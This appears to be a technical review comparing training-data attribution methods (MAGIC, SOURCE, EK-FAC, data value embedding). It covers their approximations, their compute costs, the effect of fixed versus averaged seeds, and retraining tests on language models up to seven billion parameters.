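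TrackStar is an influence-function method for very large datasets. It compresses the gradient for each module of the network to 1,024 numbers, and Quirke and colleagues consider its lower score consistent with this compression. But TrackStar also estimates curvature differently from EK-FAC, so the test does not isolate the effect of compression.

Quirke and colleagues copied their training recipe from *MAGIC*, in which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 for four passes over 4,608 passages of 512 tokens. The only differences are that they chose a batch size of 64, because *MAGIC* gives none, and raised a constant inside the square root in Adam's denominator from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$. Adam multiplies small gradients by a large factor, and the new constant limits that factor to 1,000 instead of 10,000. Ilyas and Engstrom had added the constant to stop the exact derivative from blowing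 up, so this recipe may suit MAGIC better than an ordinary one would.

With these settings, training takes 288 steps and the learning rates add up to about 0.12. Even for a parameter with the maximum factor of 1,000, more than 1% of a displacement from the first step remains at the end of training if the curvature is below about 0.04. SOURCE should therefore have some advantage over an undamped influence function on this run.

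Quirke and colleagues describe their scores for MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC as comparable to the published ones. The comparison is loose for SOURCE, because Bae and colleagues used smaller batches, averaged several retrainings per subset, and published the score only in a chart. The new test therefore confirms the ranking of SOURCE relative to influence functions but doesn't reproduce a specific score.

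### How MAGIC works

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice in training. The final measurement then depends only on the weight of each training example, and MAGIC computes the measurement's exact derivative with respect to all of these weights at once. Like the algorithm of Hara and colleagues, MAGIC starts from the query gradient and works backwards through training one step at a time.

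At each step, MAGIC uses the exact curvature of the batch, including the interactions between layers that EK-FAC ignores. It also differentiates through Adam's running averages, so it captures how removing an example would change the preconditioner at later steps, whereas SOURCE treats the preconditioner as given.

MAGIC avoids storing every training step by saving a few states and rerunning stretches of training from them. For a run of $T$ steps, the original scheme's computation grows as $T\log T$ and its disk space as $\log T$. Quirke and colleagues added a scheme whose computation grows only as $T$, but whose disk space grows as $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constant factors, a 10,000-step GPT-2 run would then need 100 checkpoints, which take about 150 gigabytes with their optimizer state. Storing all 10,000 steps would take 15 terabytes.

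This makes exact unrolling possible on much larger models than the 300,000-parameter network that was the largest as of 2024. Ilyas and Engstrom applied it to GPT-2 and to Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. Their baselines were TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions. The better of the two reached only about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and neither did better than chance on Gemma-2B. They did not test SOURCE.

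MAGIC also predicted the size of each change in loss, while the baselines' predictions were wrong by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's LDS fell when the removals grew to 20% of the data, as expected from a first-order method.

MAGIC and SOURCE both extrapolate linearly from an infinitesimal change in an example's weight. MAGIC scored 0.983 in the Bergson test, so linear extrapolation cannot explain SOURCE's much lower score there. The difference must come from SOURCE's other approximations or from the different quantity it estimates.

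### What the extra accuracy requires

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every query. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, each one takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. With its usual six checkpoints, SOURCE would make 18 passes over the data. Training makes four passes in this run, so SOURCE would need at least as much computation as 4.5 training runs and may save nothing for a single query. For 50 queries, MAGIC would need the equivalent of 150 to 250 training runs, while SOURCE could reuse most of its computation across queries.

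*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) treats the exact derivatives for many queries as one matrix to recover. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to exact unrolling that resources allow, but storing gradients for reuse when there are many queries.

MAGIC also has stricter training requirements. The run must be repeatable, and a small change in an example's weight must not cause an abrupt change in the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training recipes fail the second condition. One of their remedies treats the state after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, which rules out attribution to the data in those steps. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards can also overflow over a full run because the algorithm never rescales it.

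### Fixed seeds and averages over seeds

MAGIC and SOURCE estimate different quantities, so the gap between them is not a like-for-like measure of accuracy. MAGIC predicts what would happen if the same training run were repeated without some examples, while SOURCE estimates an average over possible runs. Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE against such averages, but Ilyas and Engstrom kept the initial parameters and data order the same in every retrained model.

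Quirke and colleagues do not state how they set the seeds, but they almost certainly fixed them. Their training software is deterministic, and it can remove an example by setting its loss to zero, which leaves every batch otherwise unchanged. MAGIC's Pearson correlation of 0.979 is further evidence. If each of the 400 models had used a new seed, random differences between runs would have limited the correlation of even a perfect method. A correlation that high would then have been possible only if the variance between seeds were no more than about 4% of the variance between subsets.

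To see how much of the gap the choice of seeds could explain, we can split the effect of removing a subset into its average over all seeds and a deviation specific to one run. A method that predicted the average perfectly would still miss the deviation. The table shows the highest correlation such a method could reach in a fixed-seed test, for different sizes of the deviation. The last column shows how well SOURCE would have to predict the average to reach its observed correlation of 0.431, assuming it captures nothing specific to the run.

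| Variance of the deviation, relative to the average effect | Highest possible correlation | SOURCE's implied correlation with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 4.4 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

The choice of seeds could explain the whole gap only if the run-specific deviations had more than four times the variance of the average effects. That seems unlikely, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights and the seed can change only the order of the data and any other random choices during fine-tuning.

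SOURCE probably also captures some of the run-specific part, since it uses checkpoints and gradients from the actual run. That information counts as noise when predictions are compared with an average over seeds, which is one reason ensembling helps, but it may improve predictions for a repeat of the same run. A fixed-seed test also removes the random variation between retrained models that lowers scores in the usual test. Fixed seeds could therefore raise or lower SOURCE's score.

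Even on the target it was designed for, SOURCE reached an LDS of only 0.46 for a single model on FashionMNIST. The seeds therefore probably account for some of the gap in the Bergson test, but not most of it. Neither Ilyas and Engstrom nor Quirke and colleagues measured how much the seeds contributed.

A direct measurement would run MAGIC with several seeds, average its scores, and compare both methods with averages over retrained models. Averaging matters because a ranking from one run may not hold for another seed, as *MathaMAGICal* notes. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging a perfect single-run method over seeds gives a perfect method for the average, but that a perfect single-run method can't be recovered from one for the average. Averaging would also suit the distributional view of Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

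Bergson's documentation describes SOURCE as "somewhat less accurate" than MAGIC. This greatly understates the difference Bergson's developers measured when predicting a repeat of the same run. The size of the difference is unknown for predicting the average effect.

### Data value embedding

Between MAGIC and SOURCE lies a method that follows the actual sequence of training steps but approximates the curvature. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, developed it for language models that see each passage only once, so that a passage's effect depends on when it appears. They estimate the effect of removing an example from one particular step while leaving the other batches unchanged. In the notation used here, the data value embedding of $z_m$ at step $k$ is

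$$v_k(z_m)=\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,J_{k+1:T}\,g_k.$$

This embedding is one term of the exact unrolled sum. Its dot product with the query gradient gives the predicted change in the measurement, and if the example appears several times, its embeddings are summed. The method keeps the learning rate and gradient at the step where the example appeared, and the order of all later batches. SOURCE replaces these with averages over a segment, while HYDRA follows the training run but omits the curvature.

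Wang, Song and colleagues approximate the curvature of each batch by summing the outer product of each example's gradient with itself. An early example's embedding then equals its own gradient step minus a weighted sum of the later examples' embeddings, with more weight on examples whose gradients are similar to its own. If later batches contain many passages on quantum computing, for example, an early passage on the subject has less effect on the final model. The calculation runs backwards through the stored gradients and doesn't need the full curvature matrices.

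This is the empirical Fisher, the true-label matrix that EK-FAC avoids, and it understates the curvature once a model fits its data closely. Suppose a classifier's only parameter is the log-odds of the correct label, and it gives that label probability $p$. The true curvature is $p(1-p)$, while the squared gradient is $(1-p)^2$. Both are 0.25 at $p=0.5$, but at $p=0.99$ the curvature is 0.0099 and the squared gradient is 0.0001. Understating the curvature will make the method exaggerate how long early effects last.

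For large models, Wang, Song and colleagues also compress the gradients with random projections, treat layers separately and use the formula for SGD even when the optimizer is Adam. Saving gradients during training takes considerable storage. They trained Pythia-410M, a language model with about 410 million parameters, on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. The embeddings for this run take 171 gigabytes. Once they are stored, scoring a new query takes only dot products.

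The method can divide the run at $K$ evenly spaced checkpoints, but only to process the stretches in parallel. It stores the product of the step Jacobians for each stretch, then multiplies these products together. This regrouping is exact, so the boundaries do not change the result. SOURCE starts from the same regrouping before it does any averaging. If only the checkpoints are available, Wang, Song and colleagues suggest treating each stretch as a single update. That discards the number of steps, which SOURCE uses to calculate how much of an early effect survives.

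### Testing data value embedding

Wang, Song and colleagues tested the accuracy of the predictions on small networks trained with SGD on a tenth of MNIST. They chose 100 training images, retrained without each one while keeping the batch order fixed, and compared the change in loss with the prediction. For a small convolutional network trained for ten passes, the rank correlation was 0.82 when they removed an image from the last pass only and 0.68 when they removed it from all ten. The first case is easier to predict because the effect of the removal propagates through fewer later steps.

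On a network without convolutions, data value embedding also correlated strongly with the results of retraining, while influence functions had almost no correlation after ten passes. These results support the view that noise between random seeds caused the low scores Bae and colleagues found for removing single examples. But the tests used full gradients and plain SGD, so they do not show how accurate the compressed version of data value embedding is on a language model trained with Adam.

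The paper also proves an error bound that does not grow with the number of steps, unlike the bound of Hara and colleagues for non-convex losses. But the proof assumes that the learning rate at step $t$ of $T$ is $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ for some constant $C$. Those rates add up to about $2C$ however many steps there are, so a longer run under this schedule involves no more training in total. The bound is therefore little evidence that the error stays bounded when a model is trained for longer at a typical learning rate.

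Wang, Song and colleagues estimated that data from the first part of Pythia-410M's pretraining, less than 4% of the run, had a very large effect on the final model. Estimated influence then stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually. SOURCE's usual three equal segments would average this early period with a much longer stretch of less influential data.

They did not check these estimates by removing passages and retraining. However, they found that selecting training data carefully only before step 2,000 and after step 20,000 worked about as well as selecting it throughout, which gives the pattern some indirect support.

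Neither Wang, Song and colleagues nor Quirke and colleagues compared data value embedding with SOURCE. A comparison is awkward with existing software because, of the two methods, the attribution library Bergson implements only SOURCE and dattri implements only data value embedding. Data value embedding should have an advantage in fixed-seed tests because it takes into account when each example appeared in training. SOURCE may do better in tests that average over seeds, or when Adam's preconditioner matters.

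### The largest models tested

The largest model in the published retraining tests of SOURCE appears to be GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters. Bae and colleagues (2024), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (in their tests of ASTRA), and Quirke and colleagues (2026) all fine-tuned it on a few thousand passages, so these tests provide no evidence about larger models or full pretraining runs.

Quirke and colleagues ran a retraining test of MAGIC on a model larger than Gemma-2B. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 130 million tokens of text, including material related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that most improved the model's performance on a biosecurity test. When they retrained without those tokens, the test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. This shows that MAGIC can find influential text at that scale, but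 one comparison is not enough to establish how accurately it predicts the effects of other removals.

The hundreds of retraining runs that an LDS requires are a greater obstacle to similar tests of SOURCE than memory is. Fixed seeds reduce the number, since each subset then needs only one run. Memory probably doesn't prevent such tests, because Bergson can run EK-FAC attribution for a 14-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight GPUs, and SOURCE relies on the same kind of curvature estimate.

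MAGIC could further reduce the compute needed to test SOURCE. In settings where a modest number of retraining runs confirm that MAGIC is accurate, researchers could compare SOURCE's scores with MAGIC's, which take the compute of three to five training runs per query. They would still need to average MAGIC's scores over several seeds, because SOURCE is meant to estimate an average over seeds.
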